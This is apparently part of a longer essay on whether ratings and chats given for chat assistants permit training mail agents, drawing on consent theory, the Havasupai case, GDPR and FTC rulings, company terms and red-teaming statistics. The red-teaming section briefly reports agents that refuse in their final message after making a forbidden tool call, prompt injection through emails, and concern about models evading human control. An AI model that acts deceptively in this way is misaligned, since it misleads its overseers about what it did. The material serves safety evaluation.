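Her pay may also matter in its own right. *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the view that consent to clinical research is valid only if it is an autonomous authorisation, and proposes looking at the transaction instead. On this kind of view, an annotator could give valid consent without understanding how a reward model works, as long as the vendor treated her fairly. If the company later made far more money from her choices, or used them in a way she had reason to object to, she could ask whether the original terms were still fair.

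A user who presses a thumbs-up is mostly telling the company that a reply was good. Whether the click conveys anything more depends on what the user saw around the button. In 2022, when few users had seen an agent, a notice that ratings help "improve our models" probably suggested better chat replies. In 2026, the same words beside an advertisement for the company's mail agent suggest that ratings also help improve agents. On the evidence account, two identical clicks can therefore permit different uses, and the company can't interpret the 2022 click by what the notice suggests in 2026.

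The user who left training switched on may not have done anything at all. Some writers would say she tacitly consented. O'Neill warns that, by this reasoning, people could be said to consent to almost anything, since they also stay silent because they haven't noticed, haven't understood or have given up. But if this user knew about the setting and didn't mind, she did consent according to the intention account. Dougherty offers a counterexample, which Ichikawa recounts. An anarchist is willing to let others use his property but has never expressed this. A joyrider who breaks into his car still takes it without consent. If that is right, the company can't rely on the user's private willingness. She would have to express it, for instance by opening the settings, reading what the switch does and choosing to keep it on.

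The accounts therefore differ most when the annotator objects but doesn't say so, or the user is willing but doesn't say so, because the company can't see what either person thinks. The company can avoid this disagreement by asking plainly whether it may use the feedback to train models that take actions. A person who understands the question and says yes has permitted the use under all three accounts.

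### Preferring, permitting, endorsing and submitting

When a company defends an agent's behaviour by saying that people chose it, the company could mean that people preferred one output to another, permitted the company to use their data, endorsed the resulting behaviour, or accepted being subject to the system. Preferring one output to another does not imply any of the other three.

Expressing a preference between two replies doesn't imply permission to use the data. Someone could compare two replies in a demonstration after the presenter promised that nobody would keep the answers. Her preference would be real, but the company would have no permission to use it. Ichikawa illustrates the same distinction with a dinner party. A host who yawns and says it's getting late has expressed a wish that the guests would go, but hasn't withdrawn permission for them to be there, so guests who linger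 are rude but aren't trespassing.

Choosing a response also does not imply endorsing it. An annotator who has to choose between two fraudulent emails may pick the less convincing one without wanting a model to write either. Likewise, the annotator who chose the deletion plan may think that an assistant should never delete anything.

Faden and Beauchamp's account of authorisation gives another reason to distinguish preference from endorsement. They hold that people who authorise an act take on some responsibility for it. If the annotator authorised an agent's deletions by choosing the deletion plan, she would share responsibility when the agent destroyed a stranger's mail. Hardly anyone would blame her for that, and a company that doesn't blame her can't consistently claim that she authorised what its agent did.

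Finally, a person can prefer a reply without accepting the system that produces it. The annotator might refuse to give any agent access to her own mailbox. Permission to use her data doesn't show that she accepts the system either, since she might sell her choices to a company whose products she avoids. Conversely, the owner of an inbox might connect an agent but refuse to let the company train on her mail.

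### The Havasupai blood samples

Medical researchers have faced the problem of reuse for much longer than AI companies. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments, made voluntary consent "absolutely essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. It is less clear what consent to one study permits in later ones, and a dispute between a Native American tribe and Arizona State University shows how badly reuse can go wrong.

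In 1989, a member of the Havasupai, a tribe living at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, asked John Martin to look into the tribe's high rate of diabetes. Martin was an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the Havasupai for decades. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008) describes what followed, taking the facts in the light most favourable to the tribe, as the law required at that stage. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, though he didn't rule it out. Almost immediately, she prepared a grant application to study schizophrenia among them, and she won the grant.

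Between 1990 and 1992, more than 200 members of the Havasupai tribe gave blood. According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, they signed a form allowing research on "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders" but believed the samples were only for diabetes research. Markow reported in 1991 that the tribe's members were too genetically similar for genes to explain why some had diabetes and others didn't.

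Researchers kept using the samples. They wrote at least four doctoral dissertations and a number of papers, some on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The Havasupai believe their people originated in the Grand Canyon. In 2003, Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended the defence of one of the dissertations and asked how the researchers had obtained permission. She got an equivocal answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university and its employees from the reservation.

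The tribe and 52 of its members sued. A lower court dismissed the cases because the plaintiffs' letters of claim hadn't justified the amounts demanded, but the Arizona Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal in 2008. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled, agreeing to pay $700,000 to 41 members, return the samples and provide other help, according to the New York Times report excerpted in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). Markow said that she had obtained permission for wider genetic studies, and Inside Higher Ed reported that university officials denied wrongdoing. No court decided what the donors had permitted. Michelle Mello and Leslie Wolf wrote in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (2010) that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to store samples for later and possibly unrelated studies.

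The three accounts of scope differ on the case much as the parties did. On the intention account, the donors permitted diabetes research and little else. If the form's wording sets the scope, they arguably permitted schizophrenia research but hardly migration research, since migration isn't a disorder. On the evidence account, the request that started the project and Martin's warning also count. Together they gave the researchers good reason to doubt that the donors meant to include schizophrenia, and the researchers could have asked.

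The case also shows that neither an ethics board's approval nor sound science can replace the donors' permission. The university's ethics board had approved research on both diabetes and schizophrenia, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*, but donors said nobody had made this clear to them. The migration studies could have been correct in every detail and still gone beyond what the donors permitted.

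A choice between two chat replies is much less personal than blood, and most annotators probably wouldn't feel similarly wronged if a company used it to train an agent. A user's conversations come closer, since people tell chat assistants about their health, families and beliefs.

### Specific, broad and dynamic consent

Researchers who store samples have tried several ways of asking donors for consent. Specific consent covers one defined study. Broad consent covers a range of future research, usually within stated limits. Tiered consent lets donors choose which uses to allow from a list. With dynamic consent, researchers keep in touch with donors, usually online, so that donors can change their choices as new studies come up.

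*Diabetes and related conditions in urban Indigenous people* describes a diabetes study in Darwin, Australia, that let participants choose what happened to their leftover samples. They could have the researchers destroy the samples, store them and ask before each new use, or store them for any use that an Indigenous steering group and the ethics committees approved. A company could give annotators and users similar choices. They could limit their feedback to chat, ask to be consulted before each new use, or allow any use that an independent panel approves.

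*To Share or Not to Share?*, a survey of biomedical researchers, draws on earlier studies in which prospective donors often worried about inappropriate later uses, and some disliked consent that wasn't tied to a particular study. Researchers often preferred general consent. The donors' responses are reported worries rather than decisions, so they don't show how many donors would refuse to sign a broad consent form.

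There is a good case for broad consent to the reuse of feedback. A company can't list its future products because it doesn't know what they will be. Finding every past annotator and user would be expensive, and many wouldn't reply. Asking them about every new use would also mean so many requests that their consent could become less meaningful. Each comparison is one of a very large number, so using it for an agent makes almost no difference.

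Manson adds that all consent is broad to some degree. Someone who lends a camera doesn't know what pictures the borrower will take. Someone who asks for five red apples leaves open which ones, but not their color or number. Similarly, a person who donates samples to a research collection can permit research in general without permitting the collection to sell her data or give it to the police or insurers. But Manson notes that informed consent in medicine requires specific information as well as permission, and he doesn't settle how broad it can be.

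Manson's argument implies that a company doesn't have to list every future product, which it couldn't do anyway, but should still tell users whether their feedback may train models that act as well as write. Any company that already sells or plans agents knows enough to mention them. If it says only that feedback will "improve our services", users have little idea which uses they are agreeing to.

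The burden of going back to people is a reason to ask a better question at the start and to let a panel decide about minor changes, as the Darwin menu allowed. But it doesn't give the company permission for a new use. If the company can't reach the people who gave the old feedback and doubts that they permitted the new use, it can collect new feedback from people who know how it will be used. It will often need to do this anyway, because comparisons of chat replies are weak evidence about actions.

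The argument that one comparison has little effect on the model is also a reason to respect a refusal, since the company loses hardly anything by leaving that comparison out. People also care about more than the effect on the model. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that reuse can stigmatise a group even when nobody can identify the individuals, and can harm people by betraying their trust. Knowing that each of them had supplied only one sample in 200 would not have comforted the Havasupai donors.

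Broad consent with clear limits seems enough for a paid annotator's choices between texts, because little in the data is about her. The case for broad consent is weaker when the feedback includes a user's private conversations.

Giada Pistilli's *I Clicked "I Agree", But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), published by the AI company Hugging Face, is more pessimistic. It describes a "scope problem", in which nobody can foresee how a generative model will use what people gave it. For example, a voice actor agrees to record an audiobook, and a model trained on the recording later generates political endorsements in his voice. Pistilli argues that consent can hardly be specific when the possible outputs are almost unlimited. But her example is more troubling than most feedback, because people may believe that the actor holds those opinions, whereas an annotator's choice between two replies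 doesn't make an agent speak in her name.

Her "temporality problem" applies more directly. Once a model has learned from someone's data, that data's influence is hard to remove, so withdrawing consent may achieve little. Blood samples are easier to remove from use. The law professor Hank Greely recalls in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry* that Texas stored about five million blood spots from newborns and let researchers use them without asking the parents. After a lawsuit, the state had to incinerate them. A company can delete stored comparisons just as thoroughly, but the models it has trained on them would remain.

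Haseeb Javed, Shynar Mussiraliyeva and colleagues, in *Adaptive Consent in Crisis AI* (2026), propose a form of dynamic consent for data that hospitals and emergency services collect. Each record would carry a tag stating the purposes and period the person agreed to, and software would check the tag before every training run. If someone withdrew consent, the system would immediately stop using their record for new training and remove its influence from existing models where possible. Javed and colleagues report no trial of the design, and they acknowledge that such removal is only partly practical. A company with old chat feedback should therefore ask the people who gave it for permission before using it to train an agent.

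### Whether the information still goes where people expected

Besides consent, a new use of someone's information can be judged by whether it fits the setting the information came from. This is the basis of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed in the early 2000s. She describes a flow of information by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, it is appropriate for a doctor to receive a patient's diagnosis in confidence. If the doctor passes it to the patient's employer, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

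The theory separates two kinds of feedback that a consent form may treat alike. When a company reuses an annotator's choice to train an agent, the choice still goes from her to the developer as part of paid work and still reveals little about her, so few of the norms she relied on have changed. A user who describes a family quarrel, by contrast, does so to get advice. If staff later read her account to build a sales agent, both the readers and the terms are new. Javed and colleagues use the theory this way to explain how later reuse can be wrong even when sharing the information was reasonable at the time.

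The theory is weaker in new settings, where there may be no settled norms to apply. Medicine has had centuries to develop norms about who may know what, but people have confided in chat assistants for only a few years. Someone has to decide what the new norms should be, and a company that decides alone will be tempted to choose norms that suit its plans.

### People who gave no feedback

A mail agent also reads and answers messages from people who never rated a reply or saw a consent form. The agent's user can't consent for them. Manson notes that people can waive only the duties others owe them, with a few exceptions, such as parents acting for their children. The user can let an agent read her mail, and can usually let it delete her copies, since the people who write to her have no right to make her keep their letters. But she can't waive a colleague's right to have his medical news kept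 confidential, or a customer's right not to be defrauded.

The company also couldn't ask everyone its agent might affect, because it doesn't know who they are. O'Neill mentions that writers on environmental ethics have long faced this problem with pollution, which endangers people who never agreed to the risk. A factory doesn't ask everyone downwind for consent. If its emissions are acceptable, it's because they stay within limits that protect those people and someone is accountable for any damage.

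The same reasoning suggests that a company should justify an agent to third parties by how the company protects them. It could stop the agent from forwarding confidential messages, tell correspondents when they are dealing with an agent, and give them a way to complain and get mistakes corrected. Pistilli also suggests that communities, as well as individuals, should have a say in how companies use data. The Havasupai case supports this, because the migration studies drew conclusions about the origins of the whole tribe, including members who had never given blood.

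## What do data protection law and company terms allow?

The law can allow a reuse that a user never agreed to or forbid one that she wouldn't mind. The main European Union law on the subject is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, meaning any information relating to a person who can be identified. This includes a rating stored with a user's account and conversation.

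Consent is only one of six legal bases on which a company may use personal data. AI companies often rely on another, called legitimate interest. To use this basis, a company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim.

### Purpose limitation and its five factors

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with those purposes. This rule, called purpose limitation, allows a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one, and Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether it is.

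Suppose a company asked users in 2023 to rate its chat assistant's replies and told them the ratings would help improve the assistant. It now wants to use the ratings, and the conversations stored with them, to train an agent that acts in users' email accounts.

The first factor is the link between the two purposes. Here the link is fairly close, because the company is still training a model to help its own users and an agent also writes replies. It would be weaker if the company wanted the ratings for a model that screens job applicants.

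The next factor is the context in which the company collected the data, including its relationship with users. Users have accounts, so the company can easily tell them about its plans. But someone who rated a reply in 2023 probably didn't expect the rating to help train software that deletes email.

The company also has to consider the nature of the data. A thumbs-up on a recipe reveals almost nothing, but a rated conversation about depression is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's highest court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban on using sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Almost all large collections of chats probably contain some sensitive data.

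The fourth factor is the possible consequences for the people the data is about. For example, a model might repeat part of a user's conversation to a stranger. The risk that the agent destroys someone else's mail hardly counts here, because that person may not appear in the training data.

Finally, there are safeguards. The company could remove names, leave out conversations on sensitive subjects, and give users time to object before training begins.

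My 2023 example has no certain answer, and a few facts would change it:

| Fact | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The company keeps only totals, such as the share of replies that users liked | The data is no longer personal, so the GDPR doesn't apply |
| It removes names but keeps the conversations | The data is probably still personal, because the text can identify people |
| Users consented to the improvement of chat replies and nothing else | The company generally has to ask again |
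| It relied on legitimate interest, and its notice mentioned agents | The reuse is probably compatible |
| It relied on legitimate interest, and its notice mentioned only chat | The answer depends on what the conversations contain and on the safeguards |

Consent covers only the purpose that the company described. If a company could ask for consent to one use and then argue that another was compatible, the original request would be pointless. The company doesn't need the compatibility test if users give new consent for the agent.

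### What the regulators say

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. *Generative AI second call for evidence*, from the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considers the reuse of training data. A developer who trains a second model on the same data must check whether this is compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. According to the ICO, a key factor is what people reasonably expected when the processing of their data began. A notice that first mentions agents in 2026 therefore does little to justify training agents on ratings from 2023.

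The ICO also considers developing a model and developing an application based on it to be different purposes. One language model could support separate tools for brainstorming, answering customers' emails and writing contracts. The company has to explain each purpose separately, and the ICO warns that a purpose as broad as "developing a generative AI model" will be hard to defend. On this view, developing a mail agent is a new purpose even if it uses the chat assistant's model unchanged, though a new purpose can still be compatible with the old one. The document is a consultation on the ICO's emerging thinking, so it doesn't settle the law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten the compatibility rules, but the five factors are much the same.

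The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gave its view of AI models in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) deals with legitimate interest and with what happens when a company has trained a model unlawfully. It expressly does not analyse the compatibility test, noting only that the test may be relevant.

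The Board accepts that developing a conversational agent to assist users can be a legitimate interest. But it says that mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't prove that users could reasonably expect it. Regulators should also consider the service, the users' relationship with the company, the privacy settings and the model's potential further uses. The Board notes that in the Meta case, the EU's highest court doubted that improving a product could outweigh users' interests when the processing was so extensive and unexpected, especially if the user was a child.

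The company must also show that using the data will serve its aim and that no less intrusive method would achieve it. Ratings of chat replies don't show whether users want an agent to delete their mail, so a company would struggle to argue that it needs those ratings to teach an agent when to delete. It could instead run the agent on invented mailboxes and pay people to judge the results. The company would have a better argument for reusing chat ratings if it wanted the agent to write clearer messages.

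If a regulator finds that a company used personal data unlawfully, it can fine the company or order it to erase the data. If that isn't enough, the regulator can order the company to erase the model itself, provided this is proportionate. A company that deploys someone else's model is expected to check how the developer obtained the training data, in more detail when the risks are higher.

But the Board makes an exception for anonymous models. A model qualifies only if the chance of extracting personal data about the people in its training data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. If a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, and using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR no longer applies to that use. The earlier breach shouldn't then make the later use unlawful. (The company may still face a penalty for the breach.)

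### The Digital Omnibus in late 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One of them, Article 88c, would confirm that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Member states resisted at first. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they opposed the new article in their compromise text of April 2026.

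But on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that includes a version of the article, numbered 88bis. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Article 88bis would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Many companies already rely on this basis, but its use for AI training has been legally disputed.

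None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can begin only after that. A separate part of the package, which changes deadlines in the EU's AI Act, has been in force since July 2026.

White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council's text keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to narrow that definition, which would have put more training data outside the GDPR.

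The campaign group noyb thinks the new article would remove almost every limit. Its *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”* (2026) argues that companies could use chats and posts written decades ago, including by people who were never their customers. It also dismisses the article's safeguards, such as the right to object, as references to existing duties.

noyb is right that those safeguards add little. But a legal basis and a compatible purpose are separate requirements, and Article 88bis, as KIberblick describes it, deals with the first. The company with the 2023 ratings would find it easier to justify training as such, and might still have to explain why an agent is compatible with a promise to improve chat. Whether courts would keep the two questions apart in practice is hard to predict, since regulators look at people's expectations in answering both.

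### When the data has become a model

Purpose limitation applies only to personal data, so it may not cover a model trained on that data. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a January 2024 preprint by the philosopher Mühlhoff and the lawyer Ruschemeier, illustrates this gap with a hypothetical hospital. Psychiatric patients volunteer recordings of their voices and their medical records for research. The hospital uses this data to train an anonymous model that predicts depression or anxiety from speech. It may then sell the model to an insurer, which could run it on calls from people applying for insurance.

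While the patients' recordings were still personal data, their use would have been restricted to medical research, but the model has no such restriction, even though it is much more useful to the insurer. The GDPR does apply when the insurer uses the model on a particular applicant, but applicants may have to agree to this to get insurance. The hospital could also share the anonymised recordings, and the insurer could train its own model on them.

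Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules to close the gap. The first would let a developer train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. The second would require anyone who trains a model on an existing dataset to be able to prove why the data was originally collected, even if it is now anonymous, and to keep the new model to those purposes.

These duties would come with supervision. Before training a model, a developer would assess what it could be used for, including uses the developer doesn't intend. If any of these uses were high-risk, the developer would have to enter the model in a public register. If the developer intended to publish the model freely, a regulator could refuse permission or require the developer to keep the model on its own servers and control who uses it.

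In this example, the GDPR protects the patients in the training data, whereas the proposal is meant to protect the insurance applicants, who never met the researchers but bear the harm. A mail agent raises the same problem, because the people most at risk may be the user's correspondents. Even if the chat model behind the agent is anonymous, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's first rule would require the company to ask whether the users who rated the model's replies gave their ratings for a use like the mail agent.

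Researchers have long complained that purpose limitation prevents unexpected discoveries, because they can't predict what they will find in a large dataset. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that the rules they propose restrict the use of the finished model more than the research, and that volunteers will share data more readily if they trust that it won't end up with an insurer. This reply is convincing for a hospital but less so for an AI company, whose users rarely think of rating a response as donating data to research.

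A rule that limits a model to purposes common to all its training data is harder to apply to general assistants. Developers train them on forum posts, books, annotators' comparisons and users' ratings, which people produced for different reasons and which may have no purpose in common. If a developer may describe the common purpose as "helping people with their tasks", the rule permits nearly everything, including the mail agent. The ICO's objection to very broad purposes applies here too, but the ICO doesn't say how narrow a general model's purpose could be.

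The rules could also prevent reuse that makes agents safer. Anthropic's researchers found that training on chats that gave advice about ethical dilemmas greatly reduced an agent's misbehaviour. Anthropic made those chats for this purpose, so the rules would not have stopped it from using them. But a company that found equally useful material in its users' old chats might have to leave it out, and the people the agent corresponds with would be worse off.

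Enforcement is also a problem. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise Article 6(4) because companies judge for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible, but their own proposal would also have the developer carry out the risk assessment that decides whether it must register. The public register would at least let outsiders challenge the result, which they can't do when a company keeps its compatibility test private. I think the register is the more workable half of the proposal for general models, and the strict limit on purposes suits models built from one sensitive dataset.

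### Broken promises in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, though some states, including California, limit the purposes for which companies can use personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly acts against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so a lot depends on what a company promised.

The FTC's leading case on changed terms, settled in 2004, involved Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses. The company had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children. It then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new policy to information it already held. The FTC alleged that the renting was deceptive and that the retroactive change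 was unfair. The settlement required Gateway to get customers' express agreement before sharing the older information, and to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

The FTC repeated the point for AI in a February 2024 blog post, warning that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changes its terms to train on data it had promised not to use that way. The post is guidance and creates no new rule.

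A settlement can require a company to delete models as well as data, as Everalbum's did in 2021. The company's Ever app stored people's photos and videos. According to the FTC, Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but for most of them it was on by default and they couldn't turn it off. Everalbum also combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photos, the facial data of users who hadn't expressly agreed, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

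The FTC did not have to establish whether the models still contained personal data. In its view, the company should not keep them because of how it had made them. Such an order would also cover the anonymous models that fall under the EDPB's exception. However, both cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning. The agency also needs a broken promise or some other unfair conduct before it can act.

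For the company with the 2023 ratings, the outcome therefore depends mostly on the old notice. If the notice said that ratings would be used only to improve chat, the company could not safely rely on new terms in 2026 to cover them. If it said that ratings would help "improve our services", the company has probably broken no promise by training an agent on them. That wording may protect the company in the United States, though its vagueness weakens the company's position in Europe.

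### What the companies' terms allowed

Old feedback is often covered by earlier terms than the ones on a company's website today. The table compares consumer terms from late 2025. All four companies revise their terms often, so these may have changed since. Business accounts usually have separate contracts, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not train on business customers' data by default.

| | Could users opt out of training on chats? | Could the company still use a chat that the user rated? | How long did it keep chats? |
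|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Five years if the user allowed training, 30 days if not |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, the whole conversation | Until the user deleted them, then usually up to 30 days |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes, if the user sent it as feedback | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the activity setting off, up to three years after human review |
| Meta | Not in general in the US; EU users could object | With no general opt-out in the US, a rating made little difference there | No fixed period |

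Users who opt out of having their chats used for training can easily miss an exception for chats they rate. A user might switch off OpenAI's setting "Improve the model for everyone" because she discusses her health with the assistant. If she later presses thumbs-down to report a bad answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including the parts she wasn't rating. Anthropic made a similar exception for feedback and kept the feedback for five years.

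Until August 2025, Anthropic generally did not train its models on consumers' chats unless they gave feedback or its safety systems flagged the chat. It then changed its terms and asked users to choose whether to allow training on their chats and on consumer-account sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The new terms applied only to new conversations and to old ones that a user resumed. This largely avoids the problem in Gateway Learning, but someone who reopened a chat from 2024 to ask one more question brought the whole chat under the new terms. Users who allowed training and later changed their minds could stop future training but not undo past training.

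OpenAI treated some of the data its agents collected differently from ordinary chats. When it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it trained on users' chats in the browser if they allowed this for ChatGPT, but it trained on the web pages they visited only if they turned on a further setting. With Operator, an earlier agent that used a browser on its own, OpenAI could keep deleted sessions and screenshots for up to 90 days, three times as long as deleted chats.

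A separate training setting for agents makes sense because their sessions contain other people's information. A chat contains what the user typed or uploaded, but an agent sorting a user's inbox reads messages from everyone who writes to her. A single setting for both would let her opt her correspondents' messages into training without telling them.

Meta's terms show how much "improvement" can cover. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see, though not at first in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Someone who asked Meta AI about hiking might then see advertisements for boots. Unlike Gateway, Meta told users about the change in advance, but they could opt out only by not using the AI.

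None of the four companies limited training to chat products. Anthropic's terms, for example, covered developing other products and services. These terms therefore probably allowed the companies to use ratings to train an agent. European law still requires the new purpose to be compatible with the original one, and a user who never read the terms may reasonably feel that she agreed to less.

### The sale of Character.AI users' chats

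Terms also have to keep applying after a company changes owner. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026 and put its users' data up for sale with the rest of the business. Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reports that a group of state attorneys general asked the court to deal with privacy and the protection of minors before allowing any sale of data.

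Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia had joined the objection by late November. Maryland's attorney general said children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears". Bell (2026) reports in *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories* that officials said the sale would include sexually explicit conversations with children.

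Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the chats of 2.1 million minors were due to be auctioned on 1 December. The attorneys general argued that Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data. The only bidder the company had disclosed was set up a day before being picked, so it had no record users could check to judge how it would treat their chats.

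Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids it to transfer customers' personal information can sell that information only if the sale complies with the policy or a court specifically approves it after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise. Congress added this rule in 2005, after a dispute over Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that had promised never to share its customer list and then tried to sell it. The FTC sued and agreed to a settlement that would have allowed a sale only to a buyer in a related business who accepted the old privacy policy.

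If a buyer uses the chats only to keep the service running, their use will stay close to what people expected. If it trains a sales agent on them, the chats will have a new purpose as well as a new holder, and people who confided in an invented friend will have helped build something that sells to strangers. The court could prevent this by approving the sale on condition that the buyer keeps the old promises and asks users before any new use.

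The court could also exclude the minors' chats from a sale, but that might not be enough to protect the minors. If Character.AI trained its models on those chats, excluding them would not remove what the models learned, and a buyer could acquire the models along with the platform. An order like the one against Everalbum could also cover the models.

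## What does a red-team approval cover, and when must it be renewed?

Even if a company has the right to use old feedback in a new product, it may not have a current decision that the product is safe to release. That decision is usually based on red-teaming. Suppose the company in the inbox case red-teamed its chat assistant in January, found no serious failures and approved the release. In June it wants to connect the same model to users' mailboxes.

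The January result describes how one version of the model, with the tools and filters it had then, behaved when particular people attacked it for a limited time. Any of these conditions can change. A later version may comply with requests that the January version refused. The January testers may have known a lot about fraud without knowing anything about instructions hidden in emails. Attackers have more time than testers, and they share methods that work. In June the model will also have a tool that the January testers never saw.

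### What 1,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the testers made 1,000 attempts and saw no failures. If the model fails at a rate p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test series, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. When no attempt produces a failure, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

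The 0.3% is a ceiling and not an estimate. The true rate could be 0.01%, or zero, and the tests can't tell these apart.

The 0.3% ceiling assumes that the tests are independent and that the testers notice every failure, and red-teaming often breaks these assumptions. If the testers tried 100 methods and reworded each one ten times, and the ten versions always succeed or fail together, they effectively ran 100 tests, and the ceiling rises to 3%. If the tests are independent but the testers miss half the failures, the ceiling doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. Testers who read only an agent's final message can miss failures, since Cartagena and Teixeira found models that refused in that message after making the forbidden tool call.

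The tests must also resemble the use. Red-teamers choose difficult cases, so ordinary users may see fewer failures than the testers did. A skilled attacker may see far more, because they can keep using any method that works.

Small risks add up over the many steps of an agent's task. If an agent failed at 0.3% of steps, about 45% of 200-step tasks would contain at least one failure (1 − 0.997^200).

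| Failure rate per step | Clean tests needed to rule out a higher rate | Chance of a failure in 20 steps | Chance of a failure in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | about 1,000 | 6% | 45% |
| 0.03% | about 10,000 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 0.003% | about 100,000 | 0.06% | 0.6% |

These figures assume that every step is equally risky and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the others. If failures cluster in a few unusual inboxes, fewer than 45% of tasks will contain a failure. If the agent gets worse as its session grows, as Summer Yue's agent apparently did, long tasks will go wrong more often than we would estimate from short ones. The figures also don't predict what the June mail agent will do, because taking a step in a mailbox differs from replying to a red-teamer.

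A company can avoid some of these assumptions by testing whole tasks. If an agent completes 299 tasks without a failure, its failure rate per task is below 1% with 95% confidence, however its steps affect each other. At 200 steps per task, this takes about 60,000 steps, roughly as many as the company would have to test individually to get the same upper bound. The tasks still have to be like the ones that users will set, because even a million chat tests without a failure would give no upper bound on how often the model deletes the wrong email.

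### Whether a model can be safe by itself

The arithmetic assumes that the failure rate is a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without saying where and how people will use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To guarantee that the model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. So red-teaming can show whether the model refuses openly criminal requests, but not that people will use its emails honestly. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have red-teamers look for early signs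 of what attackers can now do, so that others can prepare defences such as better email scanners.

They allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also say that their essay is mostly about misuse and that the argument applies less strongly to many other failures. But it fits accidents with agents rather well, since a model that misjudges old mail can't delete any of it until it has access to a mailbox.

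Safety engineers in other industries already assess systems for specific conditions of use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that they assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts and speed limits, whereas research on the most advanced AI models typically looks at properties that don't depend on one application, such as whether the model can evade human control.

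Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to address a danger in the model and sometimes in the system around it, so blanket statements either way don't help. The case for applying a red-team result to a new use is strongest when the result concerns something the model can't do. If a model can't plan a serious cyberattack even with good tools and expert help, connecting it to a mailbox probably won't enable it to.

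*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out what such an inability argument has to show. First, a red team works out how people or the model itself could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. It then designs proxy tasks that are easier to test. A model that fails these tasks must be unable to carry out the catastrophic plans. The model has to fail even after the developer trains it to do the tasks, and there must be good reason to think that this training brings out whatever ability the model has. Finally, the model has to remain incapable as it learns or people modify it during use.

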